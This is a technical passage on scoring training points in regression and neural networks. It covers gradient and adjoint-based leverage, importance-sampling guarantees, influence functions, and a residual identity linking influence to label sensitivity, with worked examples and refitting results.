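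The choice of layers matters for a similar reason. Calculating gradients for every parameter takes a lot of compute, so people often use only the last layer. If that layer is linear, its gradient is the list of activations that enter it, and the score is ordinary leverage with those activations as inputs. Adding the other layers can only raise a point's leverage, because it gives the model more ways to fit the point's label. The same is true of damped leverage if $\lambda$ is unchanged. The increase is much larger for some points than for others.

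In the small network $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, with $a = b = 1$ and training inputs 1, 3 and 4, the leverage ranking depends on which parameters are included. When computed from the gradient with respect to the last-layer parameter $a$ alone, the leverages are 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39, so the input 1 ranks last. When computed from the gradients with respect to both parameters, they are 0.998, 0.48 and 0.53, so the input 1 ranks first. The function $\tanh$ rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, and the input 1 alone determines $b$ because it is the only one on the steep part of the curve.

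Last-layer leverage misses this kind of dependence, but it may be enough if the goal is only to check whether a point is unusual at the final layer.

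## Scoring points with gradients averaged from zero to the trained weights

Gradient leverage uses each point's gradient only at the trained parameters. In *Importance Sampling for Nonlinear Models*, Rajmohan and Roosta (2025) instead average the gradient along the straight line from all-zero parameters to the trained ones, and add one more number per point, which for squared error is the label. They designed the resulting score, adjoint-based leverage, mainly to choose a small subset of the data to train on, but also propose it for finding outliers. For one common kind of network, the score is gradient leverage plus a term for how badly the model fits the point.

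### The averaged gradient

Let $u_i(\theta)$ be the quantity that the training loss squares. For squared error it is the prediction minus the label, $u_i(\theta) = f(x_i;\theta) - y_i$, which is the residual with its sign reversed. Now multiply the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, $u_i(t\hat\theta)$ changes at the rate $\hat\theta^\top \nabla u_i(t\hat\theta)$, and adding up the changes gives

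$$u_i(\hat\theta) = u_i(0) + \hat\theta^\top \bar g_i, \qquad \bar g_i = \int_0^1 \nabla_\theta u_i(t\hat\theta)\,dt.$$

Rajmohan and Roosta call the map from $\hat\theta$ to $\bar g_i$ the adjoint operator of $u_i$. The identity expresses a nonlinear model as a starting value plus the inner product of $\bar g_i$ with the parameters, as in linear regression, except that $\bar g_i$ generally depends on $\hat\theta$ instead of being just the input. The model only has to be differentiable almost everywhere along the line, so the identity also covers networks with kinks.

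With one parameter, the averaged gradient is the slope of the chord between the predictions at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = \hat\theta$. For $f(x;\theta) = e^{\theta x}$ with $\hat\theta = 0.5$, the prediction at $x = 4$ rises from 1 to 7.39 as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.5, so the averaged gradient is $6.39/0.5 = 12.8$. The ordinary gradient at the trained value is 29.6. The identity gives the right prediction, $1 + 0.5 \times 12.8 = 7.4$, but using the ordinary gradient in the same formula would give 15.8.

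Most models need a numerical approximation to the integral, which requires one gradient computation for each value of $t$. In this example, averaging the gradients at $t$ = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 gives 12.6, about 1% too low. In larger models, the identity is a partial check on the approximation, because $\hat\theta^\top\bar g_i$ should equal the output at the trained weights minus the output at zero.

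### Models that need no integral

A function $h(\theta)$ is positively homogeneous of degree $\alpha$ if multiplying all the parameters by any $t > 0$ multiplies $h$ by $t^\alpha$. Its gradient at $t\theta$ is $t^{\alpha-1}$ times its gradient at $\theta$. All the gradients along the line therefore point the same way and differ only in length. If the model applies a further function $g$ to $h$, Rajmohan and Roosta show that

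$$\bar g_i = \frac{g(h(\hat\theta)) - g(0)}{\alpha\, h(\hat\theta)}\,\nabla_\theta h(\hat\theta),$$

with $g'(0)/\alpha$ as the factor when $h(\hat\theta) = 0$.

In logistic regression, $h$ is the logit, $\alpha = 1$ and $g$ turns the logit into a probability. The factor is $\tanh(h/2)/(2h)$, which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.099 at a logit of 5. (The paper has a minus sign here, which does not affect the scores.) The ordinary gradient of the probability shrinks much faster, from 0.25 to 0.007 times the input. Averaging therefore keeps some weight on points the classifier is nearly certain about.

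The most useful case is a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$f(x;\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^m a_j \max(b_j^\top x,\, 0).$$

Doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four, so $\alpha = 2$, and with no further function $g$ the averaged gradient is half the ordinary one. The entries for neuron $j$ are

$$\tfrac12\max(b_j^\top x, 0) \;\text{ for } a_j, \qquad \tfrac12 a_j x \;\text{ for } b_j \text{ if } b_j^\top x > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

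For an active neuron, multiplying these entries by the weights and adding gives $\tfrac12 a_j b_j^\top x + \tfrac12 a_j b_j^\top x = a_j b_j^\top x$, which is the neuron's contribution to the output. An inactive neuron's entries are all zero, so if every neuron is inactive at some input, the averaged gradient there is zero.

In a ReLU network, doubling $a_j$ and halving $b_j$ leaves the output unchanged, so each hidden neuron contributes one direction in weight space with no effect on the output. The gradient matrix $J$ therefore has rank at most $p - m$, and $J^\top J$ is never invertible. Any score for these networks needs the pseudoinverse $J^+$, which ignores directions that don't affect the output.

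### The dual matrix and its two scores

Rajmohan and Roosta put the averaged gradients and the starting values into one matrix $A$, the nonlinear dual matrix. Row $i$ is $(\bar g_i^\top,\, u_i(0))$, so $A$ has $p+1$ columns. By the identity, the sum of squared errors equals the squared length of the product of $A$ and the vector $(\hat\theta, 1)$. For linear regression, $A$ is $[X \mid -y]$, the inputs with the negated labels as an extra column.

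They define two scores from the rows of $A$:

$$\tau_i^{\text{lev}} = \frac{(AA^+)_{ii}}{\operatorname{rank} A}, \qquad \tau_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\|A_i\|^2}{\sum_k \|A_k\|^2}.$$

The scores in each set sum to 1, so they can serve as sampling probabilities. The diagonal entry $q_i = (AA^+)_{ii}$, before division by the rank, is easier to compare with gradient leverage because it has the same scale, from 0 to 1.

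### Leverage plus a share of the squared error

A short derivation, which Rajmohan and Roosta do not give, splits the leverage score into parts. Suppose the loss is squared error, the network is homogeneous with no function applied to its output, and training without regularisation has reached a stationary point.

1. The output is zero when all the parameters are zero, so $u_i(0) = -y_i$. The averaged gradient is the ordinary one divided by $\alpha$, so $A = [J/\alpha \mid -y]$.
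2. The identity gives $\hat y = J\hat\theta/\alpha$. The fitted values are therefore a linear combination of the columns of $J$, and replacing $y$ with the residuals $r = y - \hat y$ in the extra column does not change the space that the columns span.
3. At a stationary point $J^\top r = 0$, so the residuals are perpendicular to every column of $J$.
4. $AA^+$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $A$. That space now has two perpendicular parts, so the projection is the sum of a projection onto each part.

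The diagonal of that sum is

$$q_i = h_i + \frac{r_i^2}{\sum_k r_k^2},$$

where $h_i$ is gradient leverage. If the model fits every label exactly, the extra column adds nothing and $q_i = h_i$.

Linear regression satisfies all the assumptions, with $\alpha = 1$. In the five-point example, the squared residuals sum to 2. Computing the scores directly from $[X \mid -y]$ gives the same values as the sum.

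| Input | Leverage | Share of squared error | $q_i$ | Leverage score | Norm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The point at $x = 10$ gets the highest possible value, 1. The deletion formula explains why. It implies that

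$$1 - q_i = (1-h_i)\,\frac{\text{sum of squared errors after refitting without point } i}{\text{sum of squared errors before}},$$

so $q_i$ is 1 if the point has leverage 1 or if the remaining points fit perfectly without it. Here the remaining four points lie exactly on a line.

This is useful, but adding the two parts loses information. The points at $x = 1$ and $x = 4$ both score 0.70, the first through both leverage and residual and the second mostly through its residual. Cook's distance, which multiplies the two factors, is twice as high for the first. If the label at $x = 10$ were 10, removing that point would not change the fit, yet it would still rank first with $q_i = 0.92$. Duplicate points can also mask each other. If the point at $x = 10$ appears twice, each copy scores 0.50, below the points at 1 and 4.

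Hoaglin and Welsch recommended checking each point's leverage and studentised residual separately, flagging the point if either is significant at the 10% level, and only then calculating how much removing it would change the coefficients or the fit. The same approach works when the four-step derivation holds for a network. The network's gradient leverages and residuals contain all the information in $q_i$ and can be computed without averaging.

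The relative sizes of the leverage and the share of squared error also affect how well the score finds wrong labels. The shares of squared error sum to 1 over the data set, while the leverages sum to the rank of $J$, which can be in the thousands. With 10,000 training points, a rank of 1,000 and 500 wrong labels, the average leverage is 0.1, but the residuals add at most 0.002 on average to the score of each wrong label. A wrong label will stand out through its residual only if a few points account for most of the squared error. Otherwise it will stand out only if its leverage is high, which may happen if the network has adjusted some of its parameters to fit it.

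For a homogeneous network, the norm score is the squared length of the averaged gradient plus the squared label. It doesn't include the residual, so a point with a long averaged gradient or a large label scores highly however well the model fits it. Recording the labels in grams instead of kilograms can also change the ranking.

### Where the equality breaks

A more general version of the formula holds for any model. Let $\bar h_i$ be the leverage computed from the averaged gradients alone, and let $\rho_i$ be the residuals from a linear regression of the extra column on the averaged gradients. Then, unless that regression is perfect,

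$$q_i = \bar h_i + \frac{\rho_i^2}{\sum_k\rho_k^2}.$$

Under the derivation's assumptions, $\bar h_i$ equals gradient leverage and $\rho_i$ is the model's own residual, up to sign. Dropping these assumptions changes $\bar h_i$, $\rho_i$, or both.

Weight decay and early stopping affect the second part. The network is still homogeneous, so $\bar h_i = h_i$, but the residuals are no longer perpendicular to the gradients. $\rho_i$ then measures only the part of the error that further fitting of the linearised model could not remove.

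Other activation functions affect the first part, because the gradient changes direction along the line. For the network $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$ with $a = b = 1$ and inputs 1, 3 and 4, the ordinary gradient leverages are 0.998, 0.48 and 0.53. With averaged gradients they are 0.96, 0.41 and 0.63. The ranking is the same in this example, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

Biases, the constants that a network adds at each neuron, can determine whether averaging changes leverage. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, averaging halves every gradient entry except the one for the output bias, which stays the same. This only rescales columns of the gradient matrix, so leverage does not change. In a deeper network, biases after the first hidden layer can switch neurons on or off as $t$ rises, and then the averaged gradients no longer give the same leverage as the gradients at the trained weights.

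Applying a sigmoid to the output, as classifiers do, multiplies each point's gradient by a different factor, which changes the leverages even if the network is otherwise homogeneous.

In large networks, $q_i$ can equal 1 for every point, as undamped gradient leverage can. Rajmohan and Roosta avoid this problem by assuming at least as many training points as parameters, and their definition includes no damping.

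### What the sampling theorem guarantees

The scores can also be used to choose a subset for training, and a theorem bounds the error in the subset's weighted loss. If we draw $N$ points with replacement, choosing point $i$ with probability $\tau_i$, and weight the loss of each drawn point by $1/(N\tau_i)$, the weighted loss equals the full loss on average. Sampling by score keeps the random error small because points that can contribute heavily to the loss are drawn often, so their weights are never very large. At any fixed parameter values, on the order of $p\log(p/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ draws are enough to bring the weighted loss within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the full loss with probability at least $1-\delta$.

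A guarantee for one set of parameters is not enough, because training moves them. The scores also depend on the trained parameters, which nobody knows before training. The theorem deals with both problems under these conditions:

- The loss $L$ is squared error, and there are at least as many training points as parameters.
- Training on the subset searches only a bounded set $\mathcal C$ of parameter values, which contains a minimiser $\theta^\star$ of the full loss.
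- The sampling probabilities $\tau_i$ are fixed in advance and are never too small. For some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, $\tau_i \ge \beta\,\tau_i(\theta)$ for every point and every $\theta$ in $\mathcal C$, where $\tau_i(\theta)$ is the score at $\theta$.

If the number of draws is at least of order

$$\frac{p\log(p/\delta) + p^2\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the parameters $\theta_S$ fitted to the subset satisfy $L(\theta_S) \le L(\theta^\star) + O(\varepsilon)$. The $p^2$ term comes from covering the parameter space with a grid fine enough to control the loss everywhere in between. The number of grid points grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^p$. The term $O(\varepsilon)$ includes the size of the parameter set and the steepness of the loss on it, so it can be large in practice.

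In a talk that shares the paper's title, *Importance Sampling for Nonlinear Models*, Roosta (2026) compares the theorem with an earlier result by Gajjar and colleagues for models with a single neuron. That result needs a number of points proportional to $p$, not $p^2$. But it only bounds the loss by a multiple of the best possible loss, plus a small error, and the multiple can exceed 1,000.

Finding suitable fixed probabilities takes extra work for each type of model. For single-neuron models with certain activation functions, Rajmohan and Roosta show that the ordinary leverages of the inputs are good enough. For two-layer ReLU networks, they derive fixed probabilities only for the norm score, assuming that every training point activates at least one hidden neuron. For these networks, $\beta$ approaches zero as the smallest permitted output weight does, which increases the required sample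 size.

### Why a good subset is not a list of outliers

The theorem sets only a lower limit on each point's probability, so very different rankings can satisfy it. In the five-point example, the largest leverage score is 0.33. Choosing every point with probability 0.2 meets the condition with $\beta = 0.6$, which requires about 1.7 times as many draws. Equal probabilities therefore have the same kind of guarantee, even though they give no information about which point is unusual.

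The guarantee covers the loss on the full data set, including any wrong labels. A subset without the wrong labels might produce a better model, but it would reproduce that loss less accurately. In their summary for general readers, Rajmohan and Roosta say the method keeps only the most important data points. Someone cleaning a data set would want to inspect those same points and perhaps remove some. The theorem applies in the same way to typing errors and to rare but correct measurements.

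Roosta also describes an earlier attempt that, for convex losses, scored each point by the trace of the product of the inverse Hessian of the total loss and the Hessian of that point's loss. This score is ordinary leverage in linear regression and Pregibon's weighted leverage, a standard diagnostic, in logistic regression. Roosta reports that it did not lead to the desired sampling guarantee. But sampling and diagnosis are separate goals, so whether a score has such a guarantee is not evidence of whether it finds unusual points.

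### Tests on three regression data sets

Rajmohan and Roosta tested the scores as sampling probabilities on data about California house prices, medical insurance costs and diamonds. They trained a single-neuron model on each full data set for 30,000 passes, computed the scores at the trained parameters, and then trained new models on samples of different sizes. They measured how much each new model's squared error on the full data exceeded the original model's, and took the median over repeated runs.

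On all three data sets, sampling by the adjoint-based scores gave lower training error than sampling uniformly or by the leverages or norms of the raw inputs. This supports the claim that the scores identify points that matter for the fit. The scores required a model already trained on all the data, so the result does not show a saving in computation, and Rajmohan and Roosta say that computing them this way is impractical in real use. Lower training error also does not establish better predictions on new data.

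### Tests on small images

For outlier detection, they used four image data sets and turned each into one or more two-class problems:

| Data set | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | House-number digits | 1 and 0; 1 and 7 |
| notMNIST | Letters | A and B; B and D |
| Quick, Draw! | Sketches | Fish and car |
| FER-2013 | Faces | Positive and negative expressions |

The image tests used pictures shrunk to 10 by 10 grey pixels so that the network would have fewer parameters than training points. The network had 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output, or about 1,000 weights. The theorem offers little support at this size, because the factor $p^2$ alone is about a million before the division by $\beta\varepsilon^2$. Also, the fixed probabilities derived for ReLU networks are for norm scores, but the image tests used leverage scores.

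Rajmohan and Roosta displayed the images with the highest and lowest scores, up to 50 of each. The high-scoring images had distinctive patterns and looked hard to classify, and some were noisy or had the wrong label. The low-scoring images were plain examples of their class. Images selected using leverages computed from the raw pixels showed no such clear pattern. In the talk, Roosta captioned a high-scoring letter from the B and D problem as an outlier or a mislabelled example.

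This evidence comes from inspecting the top-scoring images. Rajmohan and Roosta do not report how many of them were mislabelled, how many wrong labels the score missed, or how well ranking by training loss would have done. Measuring a detection rate requires a data set with known label errors. The paper's only numerical results on the image data are for sampling, where adjoint-based scores gave lower training error than uniform sampling or raw-pixel leverage on the SVHN digits 1 and 0 and on the sketches.

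The ranking of the faces changed during training. Rajmohan and Roosta computed the scores at about 55%, 65% and 75% training accuracy, the first at initialisation and the last at the end of training. Early on, the top-ranked images were blank or showed extreme expressions. By the end, they included subtler emotions, along with accessories, tears and signs of ageing. Some change is expected because the gradients depend on the parameters. A flagged face is therefore unusual for the network at a particular stage of training, and even the final network misclassified about a quarter of its training faces.

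### How labels enter the classification scores

For squared error, the label is in the extra column. Rajmohan and Roosta trained the image classifiers with logistic loss but applied the leverage score for squared error, without stating whether $u_i$ includes the label. Their formula for logistic regression does not include it, but in an appendix they extend the method to other losses by setting $u_i$ to the square root of the point's loss, which does.

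The choice matters, as the table shows for an image to which the trained network assigns a logit of 5 (a probability of 0.993 for class 1). The table gives the number that multiplies the logit's gradient (divided by $\alpha$) in that image's row of $A$, and the entry in the extra column, with the parameters held fixed.

| Choice of $u_i$ | Multiplier, label 1 | Multiplier, label 0 | Extra entry, label 1 | Extra entry, label 0 |
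|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability minus label | 0.099 | 0.099 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square root of logistic loss | -0.150 | 0.281 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

If $u_i$ is the probability alone, the label affects the score only through its effect on the trained parameters. Subtracting the label from the probability gives the two classes opposite signs in the extra column, so a label that the averaged gradients cannot account for raises the score. With the square root of the loss, a wrong label nearly doubles the size of the gradient entries.

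In the face experiment, only 16 images had non-zero scores at initialisation. None of the three choices can give an exact score of zero, because that requires the image's entire row of $A$ to be zero, and the extra entry is never zero. Rajmohan and Roosta may have rounded very small scores to zero. Or they may have omitted the extra column or used the logit without the label, in which case the labels entered only through training.

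The wrong labels among the top images are therefore weak evidence that the score depends directly on labels. An ambiguous or badly drawn letter is more likely to have a wrong label and also more likely to have an unusual gradient, so a score that doesn't use labels could also rank it highly. When using the method to look for labelling errors, it is better to include the label explicitly in $u_i$ and report the two parts of $q_i$ separately.

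## Estimating which training points drive a prediction

Leverage describes how a training point affects the fit at its own input. To explain a prediction at another input, we give each training point a score that depends on which hypothetical change to the point we consider. Influence functions estimate how the prediction would change if the point's weight in the loss changed slightly. Label sensitivity is the change in the prediction per unit change in the point's label.

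The two can rank points differently. In the five-point example, the fitted line predicts 3.8 at a new input of 6. The table shows how fast this prediction changes with each point's label and weight, where a weight of 1 is normal and 0 removes the point. The last column shows the effect of weight on the loss (half the squared error), assuming the true value at that input is also 6.

| Input | Label | Residual | Label sensitivity | Influence on prediction | Influence on loss |
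|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | -0.8 | 0.08 | -0.064 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 2 | -0.2 | 0.12 | -0.024 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | -0.141 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | -0.440 |
| 10 | 5 | -0.4 | 0.44 | -0.176 | 0.387 |

The prediction is most sensitive to the label of the point at 10, but changing the weight of the point at 4 affects it more than changing any other point's weight. In every row, a point's influence on the prediction is its label sensitivity times its residual, as it is in many nonlinear models.

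### Deriving the influence function

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how badly a few wrong values can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and took essentially its first derivative. Neugebauer writes this derivative as a limit by replacing a small fraction $t$ of the data with copies of one value $x$, dividing the change in the estimate by $t$, and letting $t$ shrink to zero. For the mean, the result is $x$ minus the mean. This has no upper limit, so a single extreme value can badly distort the mean.

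Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to modern machine learning models. Suppose training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\theta) + R(\theta),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on training point $j$, $R$ is any penalty on the parameters, and every weight $w_j$ is 1. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the trained parameters the gradient is zero, so $\sum_j w_j\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta) + \nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.
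2. If $w_j$ changes slightly, $\hat\theta$ must move to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_j$ gives $\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta) + H\,\partial\hat\theta/\partial w_j = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$.
3. Solving for the change in the parameters gives $\partial\hat\theta/\partial w_j = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta)$.
4. The prediction at $x_0$ has gradient $g_0 = \nabla_\theta f(x_0;\hat\theta)$, so by the chain rule its rate of change is
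$$I_j(x_0) = -g_0^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

To get the influence on the loss at a test point, replace $g_0$ with the gradient of that loss.

The minus sign appears because giving a training point extra weight moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the resistance of the other training points. A gradient has more effect in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain.

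Koh and Liang showed that $H^{-1}$ matters by leaving it out of the influence calculation for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training 7 appears to help the model classify a test 7 and every training 1 appears to hurt, but only because pixel values are never negative. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of the harmful images are 7s.

### Signs and scale

Published influence scores differ in sign and scale, so the definition needs checking before anyone interprets a ranking:

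- Koh and Liang increase a point's weight and measure the loss on a test point, so a positive score means that the training point is harmful. Some of their charts reverse the sign. They also average the loss over the $n$ training points, which makes their scores $n$ times as large as the derivative above. Removing a point then corresponds to a weight change of $-1/n$.
- *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front and uses the loss for the model's own prediction. A positive score means that removing the training point would make the model less confident in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.
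- Nickl and colleagues decrease the weight instead of increasing it, which reverses the sign of the derivative.

Some published formulas also contain sign errors. Correcting a label means removing the old version of the point and adding the new one, so the parameters should change by $-H^{-1}$ times the difference between the new loss gradient and the old one (new minus old). *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives this update with a plus sign, which would move the model away from the corrected label. One line of Koh and Liang's paper has the same error. One can check an implementation by computing the influence of a point on its own loss. If $H$ is positive definite (the curvature is positive in every direction), giving the point more weight cannot raise that loss.

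### What the formula assumes

The derivation needs a stationary point, an invertible Hessian and a small change. Koh and Liang made the stronger assumption that the loss is strictly convex, and so has at most one minimum. Geertsema and Geertsema need only an invertible Hessian at a stationary point, because the implicit function theorem then guarantees a unique solution near the current one. The formula describes how that nearby solution moves, but retraining from a new random start may lead to a different one.

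Neural networks often don't meet even the weaker conditions. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that their loss surfaces often have flat or negatively curved directions and that people rarely train the networks to convergence. Damping deals with the flat directions but loses some accuracy.

Influence scores still give meaningful comparisons between training points when training stops early, if the parameters are close to a minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang considered reweighting one point and then taking a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If the gradient was not zero beforehand, the step is approximately the sum of two parts. One is the usual influence term. The other finishes the interrupted training and is the same whichever point we reweight, so it does not affect comparisons between points.

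*Concept Influence* (2026) points out that removing a training point changes its weight by a finite amount, $-1/n$, but the usual estimate of the effect comes from a derivation that treats the change as infinitesimal. For the point at 10, the estimated effect of removal on the prediction at 6 is 0.176, but the true effect is 2.2. In this example, the leverage correction from linear regression accounts for the whole difference.

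Label sensitivity can also be inaccurate for large label changes. It is exact for a change of any size in linear regression, but in nonlinear regression, according to SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics*, the effect of changing a label can depend on the size of the change and on the label itself.

In the two-point model $f(x) = e^{\theta x}$ with labels -0.5 and 1.75, the fitted value at $x = 2$ has a sensitivity of 1.143 to its own label. If we lower that label by 0.4 and refit from the current parameter, the fitted value falls by 0.51, while the formula gives 0.46. If we lower the label by more than 0.5, the loss no longer has a minimum, and $\theta$ goes to minus infinity.

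Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, they took one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. When they removed each training image in turn and retrained, the changes in loss closely matched the estimates. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With damping, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

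That is a good result for a model that violates the assumptions. But the network was tiny, the retraining started from the trained parameters, and a correlation does not show whether the estimates had the right size.

The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. For a classifier trained with this loss, the influence formula greatly overestimated the effects of training points. Computing influence with a smooth approximation to the hinge, at the same trained parameters, raised the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining to 0.95.

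The same method covers changes to a training input. Koh and Liang used it to alter training photographs imperceptibly so that a dog-or-fish classifier would get a chosen test image wrong after retraining. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, changing just one of the 1,800 training images was enough. They retrained only the top layer, which amounts to logistic regression, so the theory applied almost exactly.

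### Label sensitivity and the residual identity

Label sensitivity follows from the same stationarity condition, differentiated with respect to $y_j$ instead of $w_j$. The proof that the two are related is short for any loss of the form

$$\ell(f,y) = \psi(f) - yf + c(y),$$

where $f$ is the model's output. Three common losses have this form:

| Loss | Output $f$ | $\psi(f)$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
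| Half squared error | Prediction | $f^2/2$ | $y - f$ |
| Logistic | Logit | $\log(1+e^f)$ | $y - 1/(1+e^{-f})$ |
| Poisson | Logarithm of expected count | $e^f$ | $y - e^f$ |

In all three, the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $\psi'(f) - y$, which is the residual with its sign reversed. The loss gradient is therefore $\nabla\ell_j = -r_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the model's output at training point $j$. Substituting this into the influence formula gives

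$$I_j(x_0) = r_j\,g_0^\top H^{-1}g_j.$$

Now change the label instead. The label enters $\nabla\ell_j$ only as $-y_j g_j$, so the parameters move by $H^{-1}g_j$ per unit, as in the derivation of generalised leverage. The label sensitivity is

$$S_j(x_0) = g_0^\top\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial y_j} = g_0^\top H^{-1}g_j,$$

and therefore

$$I_j(x_0) = r_j\,S_j(x_0).$$

This is the residual identity that Geertsema and Geertsema proved in October 2026. It is exact at any stationary point with an invertible Hessian. It also holds if a damped Gauss-Newton matrix replaces $H$ in both formulas, so changing the curvature approximation cannot remove the residual factor. Existing influence software can compute label sensitivity for these losses if the user replaces each loss gradient with minus the output gradient.

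The identity also implies that, to first order, raising a point's weight by 10% has the same effect as moving its label away from the fitted value by 10% of the residual, and removing the point has the same effect as moving its label onto the fitted value. In linear regression, removing the point is exactly equivalent to moving its label onto the prediction of a model fitted without it.

At a training input, $S_i(x_i) = g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$ is the generalised leverage that Wei and colleagues studied, so a point's influence on its own fitted value is its generalised leverage times its residual. For the point at 10, this is $0.92 \times (-0.4) = -0.368$. For a classifier, multiplying the leverage by $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ converts it from logits to probabilities.

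Parts of this result were already known. The deletion formula for linear regression contains the product of a response and a residual. Nickl and colleagues found that a point's effect on its own prediction is its prediction error times the variance of the prediction, where the variance plays the role of leverage. In May 2026, *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* showed that label sensitivity and Koh and Liang's influence coincide in one limiting case and called the general relationship an open problem. The identity solves that problem for the losses in the table.

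For other losses that depend on a single output and a label, the multiplier is $\ell_f/\ell_{fy}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output divided by the mixed derivative with respect to output and label. It is undefined when the mixed derivative is zero, as happens for large errors under the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For a point in the linear region, a small change in the label leaves the derivative with respect to the output unchanged, so it has no effect on the fit. Changing the point's weight still affects the fit.

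### Using influence to predict label changes

Influence was designed to predict the effect of changing a training point's weight, but people also misuse it to predict the effect of changing the point's label. Geertsema and Geertsema cite a 2023 study that ranked training points by their influence on a measure of fairness and then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked ones. The residual identity explains three ways this can go wrong.

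**When every residual is close to zero, so is every influence**, but the predictions may still depend strongly on the labels. If the label at 10 in the five-point example were 10, all the points would lie on one line and every influence would be zero. Raising that label by one unit would still raise the prediction at 6 by 0.44. This matters for neural networks because many fit their training data almost perfectly.

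**Influence loses direction when residuals have mixed signs.** Suppose we pick a training point at random and move its label up or down by a random amount that averages zero. The correlation between the shift that influence predicts and the shift that label sensitivity predicts is

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals, with each point weighted by its squared label sensitivity. A well-fitted model predicts too high about as often as too low, so $\mu$ is usually small compared with $\sigma$. For the prediction at 6, the correlation is -0.24, so influence is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right about the direction.

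**In multiclass models, influence ignores which class the label moves to.** A softmax classifier turns one logit per class into probabilities that sum to 1. Each training point has a separate label sensitivity and a separate residual for every class, and its influence is the sum of their products. Suppose an image labelled 4 gets probabilities of 0.92 for a 4, 0.06 for a 9 and 0.02 for a 1. Its influence is

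$$0.08\,S_4 - 0.06\,S_9 - 0.02\,S_1.$$

Moving a tenth of the label's weight from class 4 to class 9 changes the prediction by $0.1(S_9 - S_4)$, and moving it from class 4 to class 1 changes the prediction by $0.1(S_1 - S_4)$. Influence is the same in both cases, and it shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the recorded class approaches 1.

A correct way to predict the effect of a label change within Koh and Liang's framework is to add the relabelled point and remove the original, using the difference between the two points' loss gradients. Koh and Liang remark that their method for changed inputs also works for changed labels. For the losses in the table, the gradient difference is $-g_j$ times the change in the label, so the estimated shift is exactly the label sensitivity times the label change.

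### Refitting tests

Geertsema and Geertsema also compared label sensitivity with influence in the refitting tests that measured the effect of replacing the exact Hessian. For each label change, they refitted the network from its trained parameters and recorded how far each test prediction moved. They made 100 changes, one label at a time, on each of five runs, but only 20 per run on MNIST, where refitting was slower. They computed both scores with the exact Hessian.

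They measured accuracy separately for each prediction, across the label changes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the predicted shifts}}{\text{variance of the shifts after refitting}}.$$

Correlation would give full marks to shifts that were all a hundred times too small, but this measure would not. It splits into three parts,

$$R^2 = 2\rho\alpha - \alpha^2 - \beta^2.$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and refitted shifts, $\alpha$ is the ratio of their standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of the refitted shifts. The table gives medians over predictions, averaged over the five runs. Friedman #1 is an artificial regression problem, MAGIC contains telescope data, and HIGGS comes from particle physics.

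| Data set | Training points | Label sensitivity $R^2$ | Influence $R^2$ | Influence $\rho$ | Influence $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 | 2,000 | 0.998 | -0.416 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| MAGIC | 14,265 | 1.000 | -0.203 | -0.08 | 0.30 |
| HIGGS | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | -0.208 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 0.924 | -0.203 | -0.37 | 0.10 |

Influence scored below zero on all four data sets, so it did worse than always guessing the average shift. On the first three, its predicted shifts were almost uncorrelated with the real ones, as the formula for mixed residuals implies. On MNIST, the predicted shifts were also far too small, because the network gave the typical training image a probability of about 0.92 for its recorded class.

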